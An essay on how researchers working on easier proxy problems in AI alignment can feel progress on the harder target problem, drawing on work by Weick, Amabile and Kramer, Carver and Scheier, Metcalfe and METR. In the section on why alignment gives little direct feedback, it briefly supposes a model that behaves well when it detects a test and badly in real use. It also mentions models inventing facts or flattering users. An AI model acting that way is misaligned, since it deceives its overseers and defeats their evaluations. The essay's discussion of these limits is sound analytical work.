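# Small wins and the feeling of progress in alignment research

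## Small wins and why research on hard problems relies on them

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the field is working towards aligning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Nobody can study that case directly yet, so researchers work on smaller problems that they can finish and measure. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, in *Small Wins* (1984), called this kind of result a small win and defined it as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Small wins keep long research programmes going. They also make people feel that they are making progress on the large problem, and that feeling can be right or wrong.

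Suppose a researcher wants to know how people could train a system whose work they cannot check. She doesn't have such a system, so she builds a small version of the problem from two existing models. The weaker model stands in for a human overseer and grades answers, making some mistakes. She trains the stronger model on those grades. Because she has the correct answers, she can measure how much better the stronger model becomes than the weaker one. In January a change to the training raises the score. In February another change raises it again, on a different set of questions. By summer she has half a dozen such results, colleagues have begun to build on them, and she feels that supervising smarter-than-human systems is coming within reach.

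Her target problem, the one she set out to solve, is aligning AI systems more capable than their overseers. Her daily work with two models is on an easier problem related to the target. Felt progress is the experience of getting closer to a goal, whether or not one is. She feels she is getting closer to solving the target problem, but her scores are evidence about the easier one. She may well be making progress on both, but the scores alone can't show that.

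### Why alignment gives little direct feedback

An engineer who doubts a bridge design can build a span and load it. Alignment researchers cannot test the systems that worry them most in this way, partly because those systems do not exist. Models already outperform specialists at some tasks, but none surpasses its overseers across most of the work that matters. Every experiment therefore uses a substitute, and applying the results to the real system depends on an argument about what will stay the same.

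Having the system would not remove the difficulty, because scoring an answer requires knowing the right one, and in the target problem the overseers do not know it. The researcher has an answer key only for her easier problem.

Tests could also miss some failures. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and badly afterwards, and its test results would look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere. Developers learn a good deal when current models visibly fail, by inventing facts or flattering users, but these are only the failures that somebody caught. Developers get the least feedback on the failures that people fear most, and some of these might be hard to undo once discovered, which rules out ordinary trial and error.

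A researcher working on a hard problem needs signs of progress, and easier problems supply them every month. Turning to easier problems risks streetlighting, which means working where results are easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. Still, Weick made a serious case for working this way on social problems.

### Weick's argument

Weick argued that people describe problems like hunger, crime and pollution on too large a scale. Trying to solve one problem can cause another. For example, cities build wide roads to ease traffic, but the roads draw passengers away from public transport and the new lanes fill up. Cities then invest in public transport, run into debt, cut services and lose riders. Weick thought that people who try to take in all of these connected problems at once lose the capacities they would need to change any of them.

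Weick put some of this down to bounded rationality, the limit on how much a person can hold in mind and reason about. People fall back on mental shortcuts when they face a large problem. In a small project they can watch an event from beginning to end, see the result at once and revise their theory. He compared small wins to miniature experiments that reveal resources and barriers nobody could see before.

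Weick attributed the rest to arousal, the activation that comes with stress or excitement. He relied on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a generalisation from experimental psychology that performance first rises with arousal and then falls, and that people do harder tasks best at lower levels of arousal. Highly aroused people notice fewer cues. They lose the responses they learned most recently, return to the ones they learned first, and treat new situations as more familiar than they are. Calling a problem grave therefore helps people who already know what to do and hinders those who still have to work it out, including most researchers. Weick acknowledged that the findings on narrowed attention were mixed, and that a purely cognitive explanation might account for the effects without arousal.

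A small win eases both limits. Failure does little harm, the demand is modest, and people can see that their existing skills will be enough. Encouragement alone does not have this effect, and Weick thought it could backfire. Someone who comes to believe "I might make a difference" now faces a demand close to the limit of her ability and an uncertain outcome, which is the most stressful combination. A small win removes that uncertainty because success at a modest task is nearly certain.

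The remaining benefits are social. Small wins attract resources and allies with their own solutions, and opponents often ignore changes that look too minor to fight. Weick's account also fits Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer's later "progress principle", their finding that progress in meaningful work is the event most associated with good working days.

One of Weick's cases is the US Environmental Protection Agency. William Ruckelshaus, its first head, took office in the early 1970s with a mandate to clean up every part of the environment, and he set most of it aside. He had found an obscure eighty-year-old law that let him act against cities over water pollution, and on the agency's first formal day he announced five lawsuits against major American cities. He left air pollution alone, although it was more visible. Weick described the lawsuits as only modestly related to the final outcome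 but credited them with starting a long run of successes. The story, which he took from an unpublished manuscript by Tom Peters, supports his claim about momentum but doesn't include any measurement of water quality.

Weick's football example supports his argument less well than he acknowledged. By February 1980 the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, had won 88 games and lost 27 under coach Chuck Noll. They had won 29 and lost 26 against teams with winning records, and won 59 and lost 1 against teams with losing records. Weick concluded that the team became great by reliably doing the easy things. That is sound advice in a league, where a win over a weak team counts as much as any other. But a researcher trying to solve a hard problem is like a team that has to beat a strong opponent, and would learn little from the 60 games against weak ones.

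Weick also used Samuel Hollander's study of five DuPont rayon plants, which gives better evidence that small improvements can add up. At the Old Hickory plant, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Changes in technique accounted for about three quarters of the savings that Hollander studied, and at four of the five plants, most of that gain came from minor changes such as bringing in forklift trucks. Every improvement showed up in the cost per pound, which was what the company cared about. But Hollander found almost no further minor changes ten to fifteen years after a major change in the process, so the small improvements may have depended on an earlier large one.

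### Whether the wins have to add up

Weick thought that small wins have in common only that they move in the same general direction, or away from something deplorable. The next problem that people can solve is seldom the next logical step as a detached observer would judge it, and nobody can plan a series of wins towards a major change, because each win alters the conditions for the next. People can arrange the wins into a consistent line of development afterwards, but Weick warned against mistaking that arrangement for a plan that somebody carried out. Scattered results therefore do not prove that a research programme is failing, and an orderly history of results in a grant renewal is weak evidence that the programme is getting closer to its goal.

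He did think that small wins keep their value, and he borrowed a fable to explain why. Someone has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. Counting straight through, the person may have to recount as many as 999 sheets. If they make stacks of a hundred as they go, they have to recount at most 108 items, nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. If they also make stacks of ten within each hundred, the most is 27. This saving depends on every sheet belonging to the thousand. In alignment research, it is uncertain whether a completed result, even a stable one, contributes to the larger goal.

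Weick also valued small wins for the optimism they produce. He wrote that wins "encourage us to put the most favorable construction on actions and events". This can be a strength in politics and organisations, where people who act confidently on a favourable reading sometimes make it come true. Confidence may also help an alignment team attract funding and recruits. But it doesn't affect how a trained model will behave under untested conditions, so a favourable reading of that behaviour is simply a bias.

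### Telling a small win from a quick success

If any modest success can count as a small win, the idea is of little use for judging progress. Policy researchers ran into this difficulty with wicked problems, which are public problems that have no final solution and on which further effort might always turn up a better response. *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox of governing wicked problems* (Termeer and Dewulf, 2019) proposes a procedure for evaluating work on them. Evaluators first identify and value the small wins. They then examine whether the right propelling mechanisms are at work. These are self-reinforcing chains of events, as when a visible result brings in partners and money for the next attempt. Finally, evaluators feed what they have learned back into policy to set off new wins.

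The procedure depends on recognising small wins. Termeer's presentation *Governing circular bio economy through a small wins strategy*, on moving to an economy that reuses its materials, pairs each characteristic of a small win with a sign that the characteristic is missing.

| Characteristic | Sign that it is present | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible result | Outcomes that people have experienced | Promises and ideas only |
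| In-depth change | Radically new practices | More of the same, low-hanging fruit |
| Technical and social | Links between technical and social innovations | Technical pilots only, or new collaborations only |
| Place of energy | Enthusiasm and pride | Scepticism |
| Contribution to ambitions | A step forward on shared ambitions | A small loss for many parties |
| Barriers overcome | Tension with norms, regulation, knowledge, business models or contracts | Quick fixes |

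Depth and barriers matter most, because they distinguish a change in how something works from a success that left all the difficult parts in place. They also apply readily to research, where one can ask which obstacle in the target problem a result has removed. The energy criterion does not apply to research. Termeer counted enthusiasm as a mark of a real win, which makes sense for a policymaker who needs people to carry on, but a researcher cannot use her enthusiasm as evidence that it is justified.

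Termeer's example in Wageningen University & Research's *Small wins* is the repair café, where people bring broken appliances to mend them. Repair cafés have spread, with 1,650 in 35 countries according to Termeer's presentation. A café in a school connects repair with technical education. The win deepens if manufacturers then begin to make devices that people can repair, and the way factories produce goods changes only at that stage. In research, six monthly successes on one easier problem look much like six more cafés, which spread the win without deepening it.

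Evidence that small wins accumulate is thin. In *Small wins for grand challenges*, Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken found that bottom-up propelling mechanisms, the processes by which small wins build into larger change, reinforced one another but were generally too weak to transform existing practices. The mechanisms needed for robust change across scales were largely absent. In *Small wins in practice*, Rao, Luger and colleagues (2024) had more encouraging results, finding most of the mechanisms in most of the 16 food initiatives they studied across nine European countries. However, their data came from interviews with participants, and they judged the framework likelier to help people monitor ongoing work than evaluate it afterwards. The framework can help identify wins that might lead to larger change, but separate evidence is needed to show whether they did.

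Termeer told Resource (2026), Wageningen's university magazine, that small steps can have large effects if they go deep and somebody steers the process well. She was answering administrators who tell her the problem is too urgent for small steps, and fellow academics who tell her to attack its roots. *Three archetypical governance pathways for transformative change toward sustainability* (2024) argues that no strategy delivers deep, system-wide and quick change together, and that small wins start with depth and speed and gain breadth later. In research, choosing an easier problem guarantees only the speed.

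### Solving an easier problem first

Working on easier problems is still a respectable method, and an old one. In *How to Solve It*, his guide to mathematical problem solving, George Pólya advised anyone stuck on a problem to try an easier related one first, such as a special case, a more general problem, an analogous one, or the original with some of its conditions dropped.

A geometry exercise shows how dropping a condition can help solve a problem. The task is to draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. This becomes easy if the corner meant for the right side may lie anywhere, because one can pick a point on the left side, draw a line straight down to the base, and complete the square to the right. The free corners of all squares drawn this way lie on one straight line through the left end of the base. That line meets the right side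 of the triangle at the corner of the square that the original task required. Solving the easier problem gave a method for meeting the dropped condition, and anyone can check the finished drawing.

To get from a solved, related problem back to one's own, Pólya advises asking whether its result or method is of use, and later whether one has used the whole condition and taken account of every essential notion in the problem. Learners can have trouble connecting the two problems. *Solve An Easier Related Problem* (Jackson, 2026), a text for mathematics teachers, lists as a common classroom difficulty that students may create a problem unrelated to the original. Simplifying can help even when it yields no method. In the discussion under *Solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, one contributor observed that hard problems often rest on hidden assumptions and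 that simplifying forces people to state some of them.

The researcher with her two models can ask Pólya's questions about her half-dozen successes. She kept the fallible teacher and the more capable student, but dropped the requirement that nobody have the answer key. Her easier problem may well contain the method she needs. To find out, she has to restore that requirement, and then she loses the score she has been using to recognise success.

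## What produces the feeling of progress

The researcher with her two models feels she is getting closer to her target problem, although only her scores on the easier problem have changed. Psychologists fairly consistently explain that people feel they are making progress when a gap they are monitoring closes faster than they expected, whether or not it is the right gap to monitor.

### The diary study

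The best-known evidence about progress at work comes from Teresa Amabile, who studies creativity at Harvard Business School, and the developmental psychologist Steven Kramer. They asked 238 people on 26 creative project teams in seven companies to fill in a diary at the end of each working day for the length of a project, and collected nearly 12,000 entries. *The Worth of Small Wins* (Amabile and Kramer, 2019), an interview about their book *The Progress Principle*, explains that participants rated their feelings, motivation, performance, work environment and colleagues, and described one event that stood out that day and was relevant to the project.

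Amabile and Kramer use the term "inner work life" for the emotions, perceptions and motivations people have during a working day. To find out what makes it good, they compared the events people described on their best and worst days. People had made progress on 76% of the best days, and no other kind of event was nearly as common. On the worst days, the most important events were setbacks and blocked progress. The progress principle summarises the positive half of this result. It applies only to meaningful work, but work is meaningful if people feel they are contributing to something worthwhile, even something as modest as a useful service for a customer.

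Most of the progress people reported was small. One software engineer wrote "I smashed that bug that's been frustrating me for almost a calendar week". He was elated, although three colleagues who would have cared were out that day. Across all the diaries, Amabile and Kramer found that nearly 28% of small events had a big effect on inner work life, so the size of a step is a poor guide to how strongly someone will feel about it.

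Setbacks affected people two to three times as strongly as progress did. In *Beware of the power of negative events at work*, an excerpt from their book, Amabile and Kramer therefore advised managers to make sure that good events outnumber bad ones. Few managers seem to have known how much progress matters. When the two researchers asked 669 leaders to rank five ways of motivating employees, supporting progress came last, and only 5% ranked it first.

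The study has several limits that matter more for judging research than for managing a team. The diaries record what people took to be progress. Amabile told Canisius, her undergraduate university, that the benefits came on days when employees "sensed they made headway". She and Kramer also collected separate performance data, which let them examine whether people with better inner work lives did better work, but not whether a step someone reported as progress later turned out to be one.

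The comparison of best and worst days is also a correlation, and the cause could run either way. Progress may put people in a good mood, but people in a good mood may also get more done, or may look back on an ordinary day and pick out the part that went well. Amabile and Kramer's results suggest that mood has at least some influence on work. In one of their analyses, people were more creative on days when they felt happier, and also on the day after, even after controlling for their mood that second day. Amabile calls this two-way influence the progress loop.

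The engineer with the bug had a good check on his feeling of progress because he could run the program and see whether the bug was gone. Many people on commercial projects can do something similar by looking at a working prototype or a satisfied customer. An alignment researcher has no such check for her target problem, so she could report the same kind of good day with much less reason to trust the feeling.

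### Carver and Scheier's theory

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a theory that helps explain why a small step can feel so good. They borrowed it from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a setting and runs the heating until the two match. Carver and Scheier thought people pursue goals in a similar way, by comparing where they are with where they want to be and acting to close the gap.

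They added another feedback process, in which people monitor how fast the gap is closing and compare that speed with a standard. The standard is implicit, and it may be the progress a person expected or intended to make. If she falls short of it, she feels bad and tries harder, and if she exceeds it, she feels good and eases off. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), which Carver co-wrote, summarises this part of the theory.

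A simple formula captures the part about feeling:

F = k × (r − e)

F is how good or bad the person feels about her progress. The rate r is how much of the monitored gap she closed in a given period, and e is how much she expected to close in that time. The positive constant k is how sensitive she is to the difference between r and e. Carver and Scheier claim only that the feeling is positive when r is above e and negative when r is below it, so the straight-line relation is a simplification.

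The formula does not include the size of the remaining gap, so someone with a long way to go will feel good if she is moving faster than she expected, and someone who has nearly finished can feel discouraged because the last stretch is slow. Low expectations also make it easier to feel good, since almost any result counts as doing well if e is small enough.

Here is an example based on the researcher's work, with invented numbers. Suppose the stronger model would get 90 questions out of 100 right if she trained it on the correct answers, and gets 70 right when she trains it on the weaker model's grades. She monitors this 20-point gap and expects to close three points a month. The target gap is how far her method is from working when nobody has the answers. Suppose somebody could measure this gap too, and that it is 100 points and depends on a difficulty none of her experiments has addressed.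 With k set to 1, her first three months look like this.

| Month | Gap on the easier problem | Points closed (r) | Points expected (e) | Feeling (r − e) | Gap on the target problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 to 14 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 100 to 100 |
| February | 14 to 9 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 100 to 100 |
| March | 9 to 7 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 100 to 100 |

In January and February she feels that the work is going well. If she could monitor the target gap and expected to close three points of it each month, she would feel −3 both times. In March she feels worse than in January, although she is closer than ever to solving the easier problem. Her low mood in March is no better evidence about the target than her high mood in January, because in both months she is reacting to the easier problem.

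### Evidence that the rate matters

To test the theory, experimenters have to change how fast people think they are progressing and see whether their feelings change too. Lawrence, Carver and Scheier did this in *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect* (2002) by giving people made-up scores on a task where it was hard to tell how well they were doing. In the last of six blocks, everyone was told they had got half the answers right. Some people's scores had risen to that level, some had fallen to it, and others had held steady. Compared with the steady group, people whose scores had risen reported that their mood had improved, and those whose scores had fallen reported that it had got worse.

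Unlike the diaries, this experiment rules out the possibility that a good mood caused the good scores, because the experimenters decided who would seem to improve. The scores were also fictitious. People felt better because they believed they were improving, whether or not they actually were.

However, the people who seemed to improve had gained more points and gained them faster, so Lawrence and colleagues could not fully separate the speed of a change from its size. In an earlier paper that helps separate the two, *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) asked people to compare imagined outcomes, such as rising from the 30th to the 70th percentile of a class over six weeks or over three. People thought they would be more satisfied with the quicker rise, and they even preferred a small, fast improvement to a larger, slower one. People do not always predict their feelings well, but these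 results fit the theory. A researcher with the same preference would be happier with a quick gain on an easy problem than with a slower, larger gain on a hard one.

The rate of progress affects satisfaction more in some situations than in others. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study, found that rate mattered more when the questions described an outcome as a change rather than an overall position, and when people controlled the outcome themselves. Both conditions are common in machine learning research, where researchers usually report a new method as an improvement on the previous one, and choose and run their own experiments. A table that reports a gain of five points draws attention to the change, and readers may not ask how far the method still has to go.

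Studies of everyday goals support the same conclusion. Fulford and colleagues followed 24 people, half of whom had bipolar disorder, for 21 days. Each person chose three goals and reported three times a day how much effort they had made, how much closer they had come and how much closer they expected to get by the next report. The team subtracted expected progress from perceived progress to get r − e in the formula, then looked at how effort changed afterward.

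On the 0 to 4 scale used for all the answers, later effort fell by about a third of a point for each point by which progress exceeded expectations, and rose by a quarter of a point for each point by which it fell short. People with bipolar disorder eased off less after doing better than expected. A return to normal could explain part of these changes in effort, since someone who has an unusually busy morning will probably do less in the afternoon anyway. The team measured effort, not mood, so their results support the idea that people compare progress with expectations but don't show how the comparison feels.

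In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver gave people two goals and told some of them that they were making better progress on one than they needed to. This feedback put people in a better mood. They then performed worse on the goal that was going well and better on the other. A second experiment showed that the good mood helped cause the shift.

Phan and Beck pointed out in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect* that earlier research had focused on people who were unsure whether they would reach their goal. They saw this as a gap because many everyday tasks are routine and almost certain to succeed. The gap matters less when applying the theory to alignment, where nobody can be sure of solving the target problem.

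### How people sense that their thinking is going well

Carver and Scheier's theory covers goals of every kind, including exercise and diets. Research is largely thinking, and people also have feelings about how their thinking is going, which psychologists call metacognitive feelings. Examples include confidence in an answer and the sense that a word is on the tip of one's tongue.

In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) proposed an explanation of these feelings based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatch, called prediction error, to improve the next prediction. On their account, the brain uses changes in the body as cues to how the error in a mental process is likely to change, and the faster it expects the error to shrink, the better the person feels.

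Fernández Velasco and Loev illustrate one metacognitive feeling with *University Challenge*, a British quiz show where teams race to buzz in. Contestants often buzz before they have the answer, and sometimes before the host has finished the question, because they feel they know it. In Fernández Velasco and Loev's view, this feeling is a prediction that the remaining uncertainty will soon clear up. They think metacognitive feelings both assess how things are going and guide what people do next, so this one also prompts the contestant to act.

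This is close to Carver and Scheier's idea, with prediction error in place of distance to a goal. The resemblance is even clearer in *Mastering uncertainty*, which uses predictive processing to explain why people enjoy video games. In the accounts it draws on, people feel good when error falls faster than they expected and bad when it falls more slowly. Fernández Velasco and Loev's version puts more weight on the future. If they are right, a researcher can feel good about a line of work before it has produced anything, because she expects her confusion about it to clear up quickly.

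Since the 1990s, most psychologists have thought that people judge the state of their own minds from indirect cues, which can mislead them. The earlier view was that people sense it directly, so that a feeling of knowing arises because the mind has detected the knowledge. One indirect cue is familiarity. People are more likely to feel that they know an answer when the words in the question are familiar. In an experiment that Fernández Velasco and Loev describe, Goldinger and Hansen gave people a recognition test and sometimes made their seats vibrate, too faintly for them to notice, just as an item appeared. The vibration made people more likely to say that they had seen the item before, whether or not they had.

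The 2024 paper presents a theory based on earlier findings rather than a new experiment, and other models compete with it. Its list of candidate feelings includes difficulty, competence and insight but does not list progress separately, so applying the theory to felt progress goes a little beyond the paper's claims. The evidence about cues does not depend on the theory, though. After six months, the researcher knows her two models well, her code runs the first time and she can guess roughly how a new experiment will come out. All of this shows that she has become good at working on the easier problem, and it could also make her feel that her thinking is going well. Psychologists have studied whether such feelings predict being right by asking people to rate how "warm" they are, meaning how close they feel to a solution.

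### Illusory progress

In two well-known experiments, businesses gave customers a head start that brought them no closer to a reward. Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze ran theirs at a car wash, which handed out 300 loyalty cards that earned a free wash when full. Half of the cards had eight empty spaces. The other half had ten spaces with two already stamped, so everyone had to pay for eight washes. Of the customers with the eight-space card, 19% earned the free wash, compared with 34% of those with the head start.

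An eight-space card starts at 0% complete, and a ten-space card with two free stamps starts at 20%. Nunes and Drèze thought the stamps made the task look already begun. They concluded that the effect depended more on how complete the task seemed than on customers not wanting to waste the stamps.

Ran Kivetz, Oleg Urminsky and Yuhuang Zheng found that customers at a café bought coffee more often as they got closer to earning a free cup. The team then gave some customers a card with ten empty spaces and others a card with twelve spaces and two stamps already in place. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, so the two stamps gave only the appearance of progress. Customers with the ordinary card took an average of 15.6 days to fill it, compared with 12.7 days for those with the stamped card.

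These results don't necessarily contradict Carver and Scheier's theory, in which people who are ahead ease off. The cards changed how much of the task seemed complete, whereas the theory concerns whether people are moving faster than they expected. A customer can see that she is 20% of the way there without being ahead of the pace she expected. Customers may also have had no other goal at the car wash to turn to.

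Both experiments show that people respond to how their distance from a goal is presented, even when nobody lies to them and they could count the empty spaces themselves. Neither shows that customers felt they were making progress, because both teams recorded purchases, not feelings. Few people think hard about a coffee card, and a researcher who has spent years on a problem will look more carefully. But she is in a harder position than the customers, because she has no way to count the steps left on her target problem.

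The head start did customers no harm at the car wash, because every stamp they earned afterwards counted towards a real free wash. The illusion of progress helped them earn it. If the card had been for a different car wash, the head start would have worked against them.

### What this implies for research

None of these studies followed scientists working on a problem they might never solve, so applying them to alignment research is an inference, though a fairly modest one. If people's feelings depend on how fast a monitored gap closes, a researcher's sense of progress will come from whichever gap she is monitoring. She will usually monitor the gap on her easier problem, because that is the one she gets scores for.

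This would also explain why she feels closer to the target and is not just pleased with a good score. The progress principle requires both progress and meaning. In ordinary work, both usually come from the same task, as they did for the engineer who fixed his bug. In alignment research, the meaning may come from the target problem and the progress from the easier one. She cares about her scores because she took on the easier problem for the sake of the target, so a good month feels like a step towards solving the target problem.

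The feeling of progress is sometimes accurate. Anyone at the DuPont rayon plants who felt encouraged by a falling cost per pound was right to be, because lower costs were the company's actual goal. A researcher working on an easier problem would also be right to feel encouraged if every point she gained on it removed part of the difficulty in the target problem. But she would feel much the same if it didn't. Her feeling can be sincere and still concern the wrong problem. Examining the feeling more honestly wouldn't reveal this, because she isn't mistaken about how she feels.

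## How well the feeling of progress predicts being right

Psychologists have tested feelings of progress by giving people puzzles with definite answers, asking how close to a solution they feel, and checking whether the people who felt close were right. The feeling predicted correct answers well in some of these tests and not at all in others. In one test, people who felt close were more likely to be wrong.

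### Warmth ratings

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe had people rate how "warm" they felt, meaning how close to the solution, at regular intervals while they worked on a problem. They gave these ratings before they knew how the attempt would end, so hindsight couldn't affect the ratings.

Metcalfe studied insight problems, which people usually solve by suddenly seeing the problem in a new way. In the water lilies problem, the lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60. When did they cover half of it? The answer is day 59, which is obvious if you start from the full lake and go back one doubling, though it is tempting to say day 30.

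Metcalfe (1986) found that people who felt very close to a solution just before they answered an insight problem were more likely to get it wrong. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, suggested that this may be because people with a doubtful answer gradually persuaded themselves that it was acceptable, and felt closer as they did so.

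Metcalfe and Wiebe followed this up in 1987 by comparing insight problems with routine ones, such as algebra and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another. People rated their warmth up to 40 times per problem. On the routine problems, the ratings rose gradually before people found the right answer. On the insight problems, the ratings hardly rose until the answer arrived, so people about to succeed felt little closer than when they had started.

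Metcalfe and Wiebe also asked people beforehand how well they expected to do. These expectations predicted their success on algebra problems but not on insight problems. People were far too optimistic, especially about the insight problems. How well people in general had done on a problem was a better predictor of whether a particular person would solve it than that person's own estimate.

These results suggest that feeling close to an answer is informative when the route to it is known, because each completed step leaves fewer to do. Much of the daily work on an easier problem is like this. Nobody knows whether aligning systems more capable than their overseers is a long series of such steps or needs a new way of seeing the problem. If it does need one, researchers could feel far from a solution until shortly before they found it, and feel close while settling on something that doesn't work.

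There are two reasons to be careful with the early studies. Metcalfe and Wiebe only let people answer once they were fully confident, so people with a shaky answer had to convince themselves of it first. This might account for some of the gradual rise in warmth. The insight and routine problems also differed in other ways that could have affected the ratings, such as difficulty and the number of steps.

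### Solving magic tricks

Hedne and colleagues avoided the second difficulty by using problems that people can solve either suddenly or gradually. They showed 51 students 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. In one trick, a ball vanishes and then reappears under a cup. The magician uses two balls. Some people realise this suddenly, while others first notice that the magician never put the ball in his hand and work out the rest from there.

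The students could watch each video up to three times, and they gave as many as five warmth ratings along the way. When they thought they had the answer, they pressed a key and said whether it had come as an "Aha!" experience, meaning it had appeared out of nowhere. They then wrote their explanation and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. Two professional magicians marked the explanations, and the main analysis included 971 of them.

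The students reported an Aha for 29% of these answers. They were right 57% of the time when they had one and 37% of the time when they didn't, so sudden insight was a useful but unreliable sign of being right.

Hedne and colleagues found that warmth ratings rose by about the same amount before sudden and gradual answers, which contradicts Metcalfe and Wiebe's finding. This is fairly weak evidence against the earlier result, because few answers came with enough ratings to compare, and those had only three or four each. The study also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it didn't retest Metcalfe's 1986 finding that people felt warm before a mistake.

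The confidence ratings are more troubling. Students were as confident in their wrong answers with an Aha as in their right answers without one, with an average rating of 74 for both. Hedne and colleagues also measured how well each student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.64 without an Aha and 0.57 with one, and they could not distinguish the lower score from guessing. But when they compared the two scores directly, the difference could have been due to chance, so it is uncertain whether an Aha makes people worse at judging their answers.

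Students also held on to a wrong idea more firmly when it had come suddenly. After writing their own explanation, they chose from four possible ones. Students whose wrong explanation had come with an Aha said 63% of the time that they had picked the option most like it, compared with 51% for other wrong explanations. For right explanations, the two rates were almost the same.

### True and false insights

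In other experiments, sudden insight predicted being right much better than it did for the magic tricks. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) cites data from four experiments with anagrams, word associations, picture puzzles and blurred images, in which people who had an insight were right about 92% of the time. Several other laboratories have found that people are right more often with an insight than without one.

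The strength of the feeling also predicts being right. In one of Laukkonen's experiments, people squeezed a grip-strength meter whenever they had an Aha moment. They unintentionally squeezed harder during more intense insights, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right.

Laukkonen and colleagues explain this by proposing that an Aha moment reflects how well a new idea fits with what a person already knows. If that knowledge is sound and relevant, a good fit is a reason to trust the idea. They call this the Eureka heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing quickly among ideas when there is no time to check them all. Their paper sets out a theory and is not a systematic review, but they could test the theory's prediction that people with misleading knowledge will have insights that feel right and are wrong.

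Grimmer and colleagues (2022) produced such insights on purpose. They had people read a list of words with related meanings and then solve an anagram whose solution seemed to belong with the list but didn't. People had far more false insights after reading a misleading list than without one. They made these mistakes because the wrong solution fitted the expectation the list had given them, not because they were careless or dishonest.

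The feeling can also attach to something unrelated. Laukkonen and colleagues showed people statements with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People thought a statement was more likely to be true if they had unscrambled the word themselves than if the experimenters had revealed it, and the effect was strongest when solving the anagram gave them an Aha moment. Unscrambling "lithium" provides no evidence about how much lithium weighs. In his doctoral thesis, *The Phenomenology of Truth* (2018), Laukkonen reported that an induced insight could make a false fact seem true. Later experiments with more than 4,000 people found a similar effect on broad beliefs, including "free will is a powerful illusion".

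These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments measured different feelings. Warmth is a sense of getting closer to an answer, while an Aha comes with the answer itself. After six good months, a researcher may feel that supervising smarter-than-human systems is coming within reach. She doesn't have an answer yet, so her feeling is closer to warmth, and the 92% figure doesn't apply to it.

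Even when she does have a sudden idea, how far she should trust it depends on where her knowledge comes from. People solving an anagram recognise the word because they have read it thousands of times. The researcher has similar experience of her two models, so an insight into why a training run failed may well be right. But her experience of the target problem comes almost entirely from the easier one. Like the misleading word list, this could make ideas feel right because they fit six months of results that may not apply. The anagram statements suggest that the pleasure of solving one thing could also make a neighbouring claim more believable. Nobody has tested either possibility on alignment researchers.

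### Experienced programmers and AI tools

Magic tricks and anagrams take seconds or minutes, and the people solving them are usually novices. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar comparison with professionals doing their normal work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they asked 16 software developers how much AI tools would speed them up, asked afterwards how much the tools had sped them up, and measured the actual effect.

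The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Together they listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and they estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

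| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers had expected the tools to save them about a quarter of their time. After dozens of hours with the tools, they still thought they had saved a fifth, but Becker and colleagues found that the tools had slowed them down. The developers' estimate differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points.

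The same developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Their time forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI.

The developers probably misjudged the tools because they never saw the comparison they needed. They finish tasks every week and find out how long each one took, but they never do the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease. An alignment researcher similarly sees her score go up, but she can't see how far she would be from her target if she had done something else.

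The trial involved only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so the tools had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI would slow people down in unfamiliar or smaller projects, or that later models would have the same effect.

### What has changed since 2025

The slowdown does not apply to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

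METR (2026) thought these figures were unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The developers' belief that AI helped them had therefore affected the data METR could collect to test it.

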